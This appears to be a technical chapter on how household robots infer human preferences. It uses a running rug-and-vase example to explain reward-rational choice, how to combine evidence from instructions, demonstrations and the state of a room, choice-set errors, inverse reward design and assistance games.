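A robot that finds a messy room could also ask the owner what sort of week she has had. To use her answer, it has to weigh it together with the state of the floor and anything it has seen her do. Jeon and colleagues proposed a model called *reward-rational choice* that covers all three kinds of evidence. They treat every signal as a choice among options, whether or not the person meant to inform anyone, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to behavior they want.

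For each kind of signal, the robot needs a choice set and a grounding function. The *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options that the robot assumes the person had. The *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into trajectories, because a reward function can score a trajectory but can't score a sentence. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

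This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that an option's reward is now the average reward of the trajectories $\xi$ it stands for.

| Signal | Choice set | What the grounding function gives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in words | Every sentence the person might have said | All the robot trajectories that fit the sentence, with equal probability |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in its training environments under that reward |
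| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| State of a room | Every state the person could have left | All the person's trajectories that end in that state, with equal probability |

When Dana presses the robot's off switch, she is choosing between two trajectories, though this choice set is easy to overlook. Pressing the switch makes the robot stay where it is, while doing nothing would have let it carry on with whatever it was about to do. The robot can learn from this comparison long after she has switched it back on.

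The entry for written rewards shows why a missing penalty may be very weak evidence of what people want. If the robot trained only in rooms without rugs, a reward that ignores rugs would have worked as well there as one that protects them. The robot should therefore stay uncertain about whether people care about rugs.

### Reading a sentence against its alternatives

Suppose Dana hands the robot a tray and says, "Keep off the rug." The robot could obey by standing still, and a literal reading gives it no reason to do anything else. Jeon and colleagues discuss the same problem, using the example of an instruction not to go into the water.

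Their model avoids the problem because the denominator includes the other sentences Dana could have said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers two possibilities equally likely. Dana may want the tray delivered and the rug kept clean, in which case going around the rug is worth 4, staying is worth 0 and crossing the rug is worth −4. Or she may want the robot to stay, in which case staying is worth 4 and going anywhere is worth 0. The model scores each sentence by the average reward of the trajectories that fit it.

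| Sentence | Trajectories that fit | Average if she wants the tray delivered | Average if she wants the robot to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay there" | Stay | 0 | 4 |
| "Keep off the rug" | Stay, go around | 2 | 2 |
| "Take it through" | Go around, cross | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, Dana would say "Keep off the rug" 79% of the time if she wanted the tray delivered. If she wanted the robot to stay, she would say it only 12% of the time, because "Stay there" would suit her much better. Hearing the sentence raises the probability that she wants the tray delivered from 50% to 87%. Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning.

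The inference depends on the choice set, the sentences Dana could have said. If the robot's choice set leaves out "Stay there", then "Keep off the rug" is equally likely under both possibilities, and the probability goes back to 50%. The robot also needs a way to determine which trajectories fit which sentences, and newer systems often use a language model for this.

### Treating a room as a choice

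Jeon and colleagues' example of a trace is a carpet on one of two routes to the same place. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably gone out of their way to avoid walking on it. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, RLSP, would infer this by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that end with a clean carpet. In reward-rational choice, the robot instead treats the person as having picked the final state from a list of states, and scores each state by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it.

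The two methods can give different answers. Suppose there are ten possible pasts, and only one of them leaves Dana's rug clean. If she doesn't care about the rug, all ten are equally likely, so the sum over pasts gives a clean rug a probability of 10%. Reward-rational choice gives it 50%, because there are two states and she has no reason to prefer either. If a clean rug is worth 3 points to her, the probabilities rise to 69% and 95%.

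If we start from a 50% chance that Dana cares, a clean rug raises the probability to 87% with the sum over pasts, but only to 66% with reward-rational choice. A clean rug is informative because rugs seldom stay clean by accident, and the averaging in reward-rational choice discards that fact.

Averaging also gives implausible pasts as much weight as plausible ones. Dana might have walked around the rug, or she might have crossed it in muddy boots and then shampooed it for an hour. The second past adds almost nothing to the sum over pasts because hardly anyone would do that, but it gets half the weight in an average. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods would be equivalent only if the exponential were replaced with a linear function. The sum over pasts seems better for traces, and a robot can use it there while treating the other signals as reward-rational choices.

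### Multiplying the evidence

Once the robot has a likelihood for each signal, it can combine them by multiplying:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

Each signal has its own choice set, grounding function and rationality parameter $\beta_i$. The formula assumes that the signals are *conditionally independent* given the reward, which means that if you already knew what Dana wants, one signal wouldn't help you predict another.

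Suppose Dana calls from upstairs and asks the robot to take a tray to the kitchen. The robot sometimes mishears, so she may have said the study. It also doesn't know whether the rug in the hall matters to her. That makes four hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. It then sees her carry another tray around the rug to the kitchen, and notices that the rug is clean. The table gives the invented likelihood of each signal and the resulting posteriors.

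| Hypothesis | Instruction | Walk around the rug | Clean rug | Posterior without the clean rug | Posterior with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, rug matters | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 65.6% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen, rug doesn't matter | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| Study, rug matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Study, rug doesn't matter | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

In the top row, for example, the instruction and the walk give 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The four products add up to 0.96, so the top row's probability is 0.63 / 0.96, or 65.6%. Adding the relevant rows, the instruction and the demonstration make it 98% likely that Dana means the kitchen and 67% likely that the rug matters. The clean rug raises the probability that the rug matters from 67% to 89% and leaves the kitchen at 98%.

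The clean rug is equally likely whichever room she means, and the walk is twice as likely if the rug matters, regardless of the room. We can therefore work out which room she means separately from whether the rug matters, and the clean rug doesn't change the odds on the kitchen. The instruction and the walk give odds of 9 × 7 = 63 to 1 that she means the kitchen. The walk and the clean rug give odds of 2 × 4 = 8 to 1 that the rug matters.

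Jeon and colleagues tried such a combination on a simulated robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A written reward worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fit the same behavior and gave bad results in two test environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison between two trajectories ruled out every reward that led to the wrong behavior in any of the four environments. In this example, Jeon and colleagues treated each signal as a hard constraint, which assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

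*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applied the product to larger problems, using neural networks to estimate the reward and how uncertain it is. It combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments when a supervisor stops the robot. In a small grid, each signal left different parts of the reward uncertain. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but not elsewhere. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops mostly showed what to avoid.

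On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly the best a robot can do with the true reward, the combination of all four scored between 93.5 and 100 in six environments. Demonstrations alone sometimes did better but were much less dependable, scoring from 46.5 to 115.7. Part of the combination's advantage came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount constant, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the grids, although mixtures did at least as well in the continuous control tasks. All the feedback was simulated, and it included no traces.

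Multiplying likelihoods also worked better than learning a separate reward from each signal and averaging the results. In one grid, Baur and colleagues' joint model scored 95 and averaging scored 47. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) had already found averaging unreliable. Its average of six reward models matched the best single model for a simulated cheetah, but did no better than a typical one for a two-legged walker. Averaging can't exploit the fact that one signal is informative exactly where another is not.

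### Counting the same walk twice

Now suppose that Dana unrolled the rug just before she carried her tray to the kitchen, and nobody else has been home. The robot has already used her walk as evidence. Since she went around the rug, it would be clean whether or not she cares about it. The correct calculation uses the probability of a clean rug given the walk as well as the goal:

$$P(\text{walk}, \text{clean} \mid \text{goal}) = P(\text{walk} \mid \text{goal}) \; P(\text{clean} \mid \text{walk}, \text{goal})$$

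The last factor is 1 under all four hypotheses, so the probability that the rug matters stays at 67%. A robot that multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2 anyway would count one walk as two pieces of evidence and get 89%.

If the rug had been there for a month, one walk would explain very little of its condition, and 89% would be about right. So the robot needs to know roughly how old the trace is to judge how much new information the trace adds.

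Signals can also share a cause unrelated to the goal. Suppose an armchair has stood on the near edge of the rug for weeks, so the only convenient route is around the rug. The armchair explains both Dana's walk and the clean rug, so the robot can't learn much about her preferences from either. The robot can still multiply the two likelihoods if it calculates both with the armchair in place. Each would then be nearly the same whether or not the rug matters to Dana, and the probability that it does would stay close to 50%.

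### When one signal explains another

Treating signals as independent sometimes wastes information. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who tells a robot to "Stay away" while demonstrating a curved path around a laptop. The words don't specify what to stay away from, and the path alone might mean that the person wants the robot to avoid the laptop, stay close to them, or move in curves. Together, the words and the path suggest avoiding the laptop.

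Hwang and colleagues' system gives a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The language model looks for a fuller instruction that would explain the difference between the paths, and identifies which parts of the scene matter. If several instructions fit, it returns all of them. The system then penalizes the learned reward for changing when irrelevant parts of the scene change. In tests with a robot arm handing over a mug, they report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data.

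*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns from a driver who turns the steering wheel and speaks at the same time. To account for the dependence between the two, it multiplies the likelihood of the physical correction by the likelihood of the words *given that correction*, as in the calculation for the new rug. Turning away from traffic cones may also take the car away from a puddle, so the correction alone would change the weights on both. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", the system mainly changes the weight on cones.

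The language model also rates how specific the words are, and vague words count for less. The system's error in learning the reward was over 70% lower than with corrections alone or with simpler ways of adding language.

The correction can still count twice if the language model relies largely on it to estimate how far the driver wants the weights to move. The language model receives the correction as input, but the formula for the language likelihood treats the estimate as depending only on the driver's preferences. Abi Nader and colleagues estimate which features the words concern, and guard against a related error by using that estimate only in the prior.

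*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) separates the roles of the signals more strictly, using language to decide which features belong in the reward and demonstrations to set their weights. This suits the rug example well, since Dana can easily say that the rug matters but would struggle to say how many extra steps it is worth.

### Options the person didn't have

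A robot can see what Dana chose but usually has to guess what else she could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

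Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds containing lava. They measured *regret*, which here means the reward the robot loses by using its assumed choice set instead of the person's real one. Negative regret means the mistake helped. They grouped the errors by how the two sets differ and whether the best option was actually available to the person.

| | Robot's set is too small | Robot's set is too large | Sets overlap, but each has options the other lacks |
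|---|---|---|---|
| Person could have chosen the best option | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Best option exists only in the robot's set | Impossible | 0.228 | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every group, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The average of 2.059 comes from a few cases with high regret. Each group had 24 cases, and in the group with that average, a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the total.

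These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. Suppose a stepladder that the robot can't see blocks the way around Dana's rug. She has to take either three steps across the rug or five, and she takes three to spare it. If the two hypotheses are that she loses 1 point per step on the rug and that she gains 1 point per step, the correct inference gives an 88% probability that she wants to spare the rug.

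But the robot's list includes only routes with zero, one or three steps on the rug. She took three, the most on the list, so the robot becomes 96% sure that she likes walking on the rug. Adding the five-step route to the list would lower this to 77%, so the robot would still be wrong but less confident.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set, which makes the robot less likely to mistake a person's best option for their worst. However, this doesn't solve the problem of the peanuts, where the robot wrongly included a packet that the shopper hadn't noticed. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, while the robot's set also contained a route that avoided the lava by never reaching a goal. That extra route caused a regret of 0.666.

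The robot is especially prone to this error with traces, because it has to guess what options people had in the past. If Dana's lease forbids her to change the brown curtains, a robot that doesn't know about the lease may conclude that she likes brown.

### How reliable each signal is

Even with the right choice sets, the robot has to decide how much to trust each signal. Suppose the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 for the clean rug come from a choice between two routes, and someone who doesn't care about the rug prefers to cut across it. If Dana's true $\beta$ is half what the robot assumed, the likelihoods should be 0.67 and 0.33, and the probability that the rug matters is 80% instead of 89%. If her true $\beta$ is twice the assumed value, the probability is 97%.

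*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often use the same $\beta$ for every kind of signal, although some signals are much harder to give than others. Most people are more reliable at saying which of two trajectories they prefer than at steering a robot along a good one.

In their simulations, assuming too high a $\beta$ did much more harm than assuming too low a one. They give a mathematical reason. If a person always picks the best option, no reward explains the choices better than the true one, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. A robot that assumes too high a $\beta$ can therefore become sure of something false, whereas assuming too low a $\beta$ makes it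 learn slowly.

To estimate $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues asked people to pursue rewards that the robot already knew, and measured how well they did. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Fitting a separate $\beta$ to each person's demonstrations and comparisons improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It didn't worsen what the robot learned from comparisons, which people had answered almost perfectly. In simulations, fitting $\beta$ also helped with shortsighted people, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, because their errors are systematic and more randomness in the model can't account for them.

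A robot can't calibrate a trace this way, because it can't ask Dana to live for a year as though she cared about the rug. It might instead compare traces with preferences she stated, or assume a low $\beta$, which would give the trace less weight.

Baur and colleagues say their method needs no hand-set weights for the different signals. The formula has none, but its reliability parameters have the same effect, and somebody has to set or estimate them. The researchers tested the method with wrong assumptions about one signal at a time. In two grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when the assumptions were wrong for comparisons, ratings or stops. When they were wrong for demonstrations, performance fell to between 38% and 50%.

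In those grids, the robot had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so a single bad demonstration could outweigh hundreds of good signals. A demonstration counts for this much because the model treats every action in it as a choice, and a confident model gives each choice a lot of weight. Combining signals therefore protects the robot from errors in a weak signal, but not from relying too much on a strong one.

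### Deciding what to ask for

A robot with one model for every signal can also work out which signal would teach it the most. Jeon and colleagues measure this by the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability the robot currently assigns to the answer $c$, averaged over the rewards it considers possible. The expectation is over those rewards and the answers a person might give under each. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is true.

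In the rug example, suppose the robot has heard the instruction and seen the walk but hasn't yet looked at the rug. Asking Dana whether she means the kitchen or the study would give it only 0.12 bits of information, because it is already 98% sure. Asking whether the rug matters would give it 0.92 bits, if she always answers correctly. Looking at the rug would give it 0.25 bits, about twice as much as asking about the room, without interrupting Dana. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot can subtract a penalty for taking up a person's time from the information gain.

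In their own tests, on grids with simulated people, the best strategy was to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. A person chooses a demonstration over every alternative they could have shown, so it rules out many rewards at once. A comparison rules out fewer, but the robot can choose one that addresses whatever it is still uncertain about.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most with five queries, but comparisons did so with unlimited queries because they can involve trajectories that nobody would demonstrate.

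However, both results assume that people don't make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative signal from a highly rational person, while comparisons are more informative from an erratic one. Someone who demonstrates almost at random will probably show something uninformative, but a well-chosen comparison leaves only two options, and either answer is useful. Starting with demonstrations is therefore good advice only when the person is good at demonstrating. In the study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ was especially helpful when the robot also used the fitted value to choose what to ask.

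A question can also be too hard. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that a robot may ask people to choose between two trajectories that seem equally good or equally bad to them. The paper's method weighs how much the robot would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person could give one.

More answers don't always help, either. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparison questions. The robot generally learned more about the task with the comparisons than from the demonstration alone. But an earlier method that lacked one of the relevant features kept getting worse as it received more answers, because it treated answers about the missing feature as answers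 about the features it had. If Dana's robot has no feature for the rug, it may respond to her complaints about footprints by walking more slowly.

Sometimes the robot should change the environment rather than the question. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If the rug covers the whole width of the hall, no demonstration there will show whether Dana would rather avoid it. Their algorithm first chooses environments that would rule out different rewards, then looks for questions within them that take little effort to answer. On new environments, it did better than spreading the same number of questions evenly.

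The person may also know better than the robot which signal to use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites experiments in which language worked better than demonstrations for teaching complex concepts, and notes that some systems let people choose the type of feedback.

### What the choice of signal reveals

If Dana can choose between several kinds of signal, her choice is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it the *meta-choice*. In their model, she first picks a type of signal $i$ and then a particular signal $c$ of that type:

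$$P(i, c \mid r) = P(i \mid r)\; P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

The factor $P(i \mid r)$ is another Boltzmann formula, which gives higher probability to types of signal that would lead to better behavior. It has its own rationality parameter, $\beta_0$, because someone may be good at correcting a robot but bad at judging when to correct it.

They tested this in a simulated grid where a person could either switch a robot off or correct its path to a goal. In one layout, every available correction would have sent the robot through lava, so the best choice was to switch it off. A robot that took the alternatives into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the best choice was a correction, and the person's decision not to use the off switch showed that reaching the goal was important to them. In both layouts, this robot learned more than one that considered only the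 signal it had received.

A robot that assumes people choose their signals carefully can draw seriously wrong conclusions. This happened when simulated people picked a type of signal at random. When they chose with at least moderate care, it mattered much less whether the robot had the right value of $\beta_0$. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if a person seems to be bad at choosing between signals. For example, Dana might use the off switch simply because it is the only control she remembers.

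The meta-choice doesn't apply to a clean rug, because Dana didn't choose to keep it clean instead of telling the robot something. That would change if she learned that the robot inspects the rug and began arranging things on it for the robot to notice. Those arrangements would be messages, and the robot could reasonably consider why she left them instead of just telling it what she wanted.

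## Boxes in the hall: when an instruction conflicts with the state of the room

Three boxes have stood in Dana's hall for a month. On her way out, she asks the robot to take them to the cellar, and the shortest route runs through the vase. RLSP infers from the unbroken vase that Dana wants it whole. By the same reasoning, it infers that she wants the boxes in the hall, because she left them there for a month.

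The robot couldn't infer from the clean rug whether Dana meant the kitchen or the study, so the trace and the instruction couldn't conflict. Here they conflict over the boxes, as they will in most chores, because people ask for changes while RLSP assumes that the room already reflects what its residents want. The reward it infers is therefore usually highest for the room as it stands, which Shah calls a "status quo bias". A robot that followed only this reward would often do best by doing nothing. But the bias is hard to give up because it also protects the vase. As Shah and Krasheninnikov point out, most ways a house could be different are undesirable.

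### Adding the two rewards

In their tests, Shah and colleagues simply added the two rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{inferred}} + w\,\theta_{\text{instruction}}$$

The number $w$ sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose the inferred reward falls by 1 if the boxes move and by 2 if the vase breaks. The reward from the instruction is 1 for moving the boxes, minus 0.2 if the robot detours around the vase.

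| What the robot does | Inferred reward | Instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves them by the detour | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8w − 1 |
| Moves them through the vase | −3 | 1 | w − 3 |

If $w$ is below 1.25, the robot does nothing. Between 1.25 and 10 it takes the detour, which is what Dana would want, and above 10 it breaks the vase.

That range looks wide, but choosing a $w$ inside it requires knowing where it lies. Shah and colleagues could tune $w$ because they had a true reward to check the results against. The range also moves, because the inferred penalties depend on how much evidence the robot has. In the earlier example, the penalty on a broken vase tripled when the robot had evidence from five crossings instead of one. If both penalties triple here, the detour is best only for $w$ between 3.75 and 30. A robot with $w = 2$, which would have moved the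 boxes before, now leaves them where they are.

### Starting from the instruction

Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction to set the prior, centering RLSP's bell curve on the instruction's weights instead of on zero. RLSP then adjusts those weights based on the state of the room, and the robot uses the result as its final reward.

Take just the weight on moving the boxes. The instruction sets it at 1. Suppose that the evidence from the hall, taken alone, amounts to a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate is

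$$\hat\theta = \frac{1/\sigma^2 - 1}{1/\sigma^2 + 1}$$

This is 0.6 when $\sigma = 0.5$, so the robot moves the boxes, and −0.6 when $\sigma = 2$, so it leaves them. Somebody still has to choose a number, but now it is $\sigma$ instead of $w$.

This method's prior is implausible, even though using Bayes' rule makes the method look more principled. The prior assumes that, before the robot sees the hall, the reward Dana has been pursuing at home is probably close to the one she has just given the robot. The two should differ predictably, since she is asking for a change to something she arranged herself. A more realistic prior would be centered on a different reward, but then the final reward might not give the robot any reason to move the boxes. Shah and colleagues accordingly describe the method as another simple heuristic.

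They compared the two methods in three of their test rooms, the vase, train and battery rooms. They varied the strength of the instruction and measured how much of the achievable true reward the robot earned. When the robot always took the best action, the two methods often gave the same results, because its behavior changes only at thresholds like 1.25 and 10, so they also tested robots that chose somewhat randomly. Overall the methods differed little, though there was some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Adding also works when the two rewards use different features, which the other method can't handle.

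### Keeping the vase and letting the boxes go

The problem in Dana's hall comes from the 1-point penalty for moving the boxes. Without that penalty, the three options score 0, $0.8w$ and $w - 2$, so the robot takes the detour for any positive $w$ below 10, even a very small one.

Shah and colleagues suggest dividing the inferred reward into frame conditions, such as keeping vases whole, and whatever task the resident was pursuing. The robot would then add the instruction to the frame conditions and ignore the resident's task.

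However, RLSP outputs only a list of weights, which doesn't show that the vase is a frame condition and the boxes are not. The robot could drop any weight that the instruction contradicts, which would work for "Take the boxes down to the cellar". But if Dana said "Clear the hall", the same rule might also remove the protection for the vase.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a version of this problem in which a person's reward is the sum of a lasting part and a part specific to the current task. The robot knows the task part and has to learn the lasting part. As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, behavior in a single task isn't enough to identify the lasting part.

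If the robot can design the tasks, it can find the lasting part quickly by binary search. Suppose the value Dana puts on a situation, such as her vase being smashed, lies between −1 and 1. The robot offers a task bonus for being in that situation and sees whether she accepts. If she refuses 0.5 and accepts 0.75, the value lies between −0.75 and −0.5. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks narrow it to a width of about 0.002, and one well-designed task can test every situation at once. This is possible in principle, but Dana is unlikely to sit through a series of such offers.

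If the robot can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues guarantee only a limit on how often it acts badly enough to need a demonstration. With $d$ features and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the limit grows in proportion to $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$. If the tasks are all alike, the robot may never identify the lasting part, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy what Dana did the first time.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding constraints that hold in every task. If breaking a plate would have saved an expert time, and the expert didn't break it, then breaking plates is probably forbidden. With only one task, this reasoning tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, which is much the same error as concluding that Dana's boxes must stay put. Demonstrations of several tasks help because they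 show more of what is allowed. In simulated control tasks, the method found constraints that would have been hard to learn from a single task. But to guarantee that it finds the exact constraint, the paper requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, so a room with 40 states and 5 actions would need 200.

Both methods also assume that the robot knows the reward for each task, but a robot that finds a trace doesn't know what the person was trying to do. It might get some of the same benefit from seeing the hall many times. If boxes come and go over a year while the vase is always whole, keeping the vase whole is the better candidate for a frame condition. This isn't conclusive, because a dripping tap that nobody has got around to fixing would also be there every time.

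### Treating the instruction as fallible

However the robot combines the two rewards, it has so far taken the instruction literally, including the zero that the instruction implicitly assigns to the vase. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Reward-rational choice treats written rewards in the same way. In one approximation, the robot in effect works out how it would have behaved in the designer's environments under the written reward, treats that behavior as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, where $\beta$ is the designer's rationality parameter, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

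In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design stays uncertain about how much weight the reward should give to lava, like the robot that had trained only in rooms without rugs.

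A robot that maximizes the average reward acts exactly as if the average weights were true, so this uncertainty doesn't protect it by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw several sets of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. This robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the designer's reward literally, even without a lava detector and with a reward written in terms of 50 raw sensor readings. The task was much harder when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

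Suppose the weight on a broken vase in Dana's hall could be anything from −2 to 2. With the instruction at full strength, going through the vase scores −1 in the worst case, the detour scores 0.8 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot takes the detour without learning anything from the state of the hall.

But this kind of caution also keeps a robot away from good things it hasn't seen before, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. If Dana's detour crosses a rug whose weight is just as uncertain as the vase's, its worst case is −1.2, so the robot leaves the boxes in the hall. Here a trace can give the robot a reason to act. A worn path across the rug shows that people walk on it. If that raises the lowest plausible weight to −0.3, the detour is worth at least 0.5 and the robot can move the boxes.

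The worst case also depends on the baseline the robot compares each plan with. If the baseline is its starting state, a very uncertain robot will stay put. It then favors the status quo without any evidence that somebody wants it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests, typical behavior in the training environment worked best as the baseline, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

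### A goal that only one player knows

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant gets reward for obeying or for keeping things as they were only insofar as the person wants that. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the assistant's starting belief is the probability of each goal given the initial state, so traces in that state can affect the belief. Shah's dissertation proposes that the assistant form its prior from the room this way and update it as it interacts with the person.

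Suppose that a month of boxes in the hall makes the robot 90% sure that Dana wants them there, and the vase makes it 96% sure that she wants the vase whole. Suppose also that she would ask for the boxes to go to the cellar 45% of the time if she wanted them gone, and 0.5% of the time if she wanted them kept. Hearing the request raises the probability that she wants them gone from 10% to 91%. The probability that she wants the vase whole stays at 96%, because she is equally likely to make the request whether or not she cares about the vase.

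The update doesn't need $w$ because it treats the instruction and the trace as evidence about a single set of wishes, whereas adding rewards treats them as competing wishes that should each be partly satisfied. The robot still has to estimate the 45% and the 0.5%, but these are facts about how people make requests, which somebody could measure. The update also allows for other explanations, such as the boxes being too heavy for Dana to lift, in which case she may never have wanted them in the hall.

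A strong prior can be hard to correct, however. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 25%. The person puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes the person is just doing the task, it calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would have made this move half the time. Its probability for the first shape therefore rises only to 40%, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape.

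The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person chooses moves knowing the robot will draw inferences from them. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where it couldn't be misread, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes a robot easier to correct even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Their argument is a reply to concerns like Milli and Dragan's about mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support it with calculations for the block example, not tests on people. The person in their example also can't speak, whereas Dana can say "No, the other ones", which should be enough to overcome a bad prior unless the robot is almost certain.

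### Does this work with many goals?

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player in a Minecraft-like world builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to work out how to help by watching what the player does. The score goes up by one for each correct block and down by one for each incorrect block.

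A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build little or nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned mainly that placing blocks loses points. This is another way an assistant can end up favoring the status quo. AssistanceZero avoids this by separating prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

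With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built only 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If AssistanceZero made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest.

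This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while it is still unsure which of an enormous number of goals is right. It is weaker evidence about Dana's hall. The players gave no spoken instructions, so none could conflict with a trace, and a misplaced block is easier to undo than a broken vase. There is also no proof that AssistanceZero plays optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when the players want the same thing.

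### Asking Dana

Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better to tell the person about a conflict than to resolve it alone. If the robot keeps a full posterior, it can look for features it is confident about but that conflict with the instruction, and ask the person about them.

Some uncertainties aren't worth asking about. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana cares about the vase. The detour scores 0.8 whether or not she does. If the robot knew which was true, it would score 0.8 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.9. Asking is therefore worth 0.1, and if the trouble to Dana outweighs that, the robot should take the detour without asking.

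Now suppose there is a fourth box, open, with Dana's umbrellas in it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that "the boxes" includes this one. Moving it gains 1 if she wants it moved and loses 1 if she doesn't, so moving it and leaving it are both worth 0 on average. Knowing whether she wants it moved is worth 0.5. Both questions would give the robot one bit of information, but the one about the umbrellas is worth five times as much.

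In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to make this comparison. The assistant proposes several interpretations of a request, simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on cooking tasks in a simulated home, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

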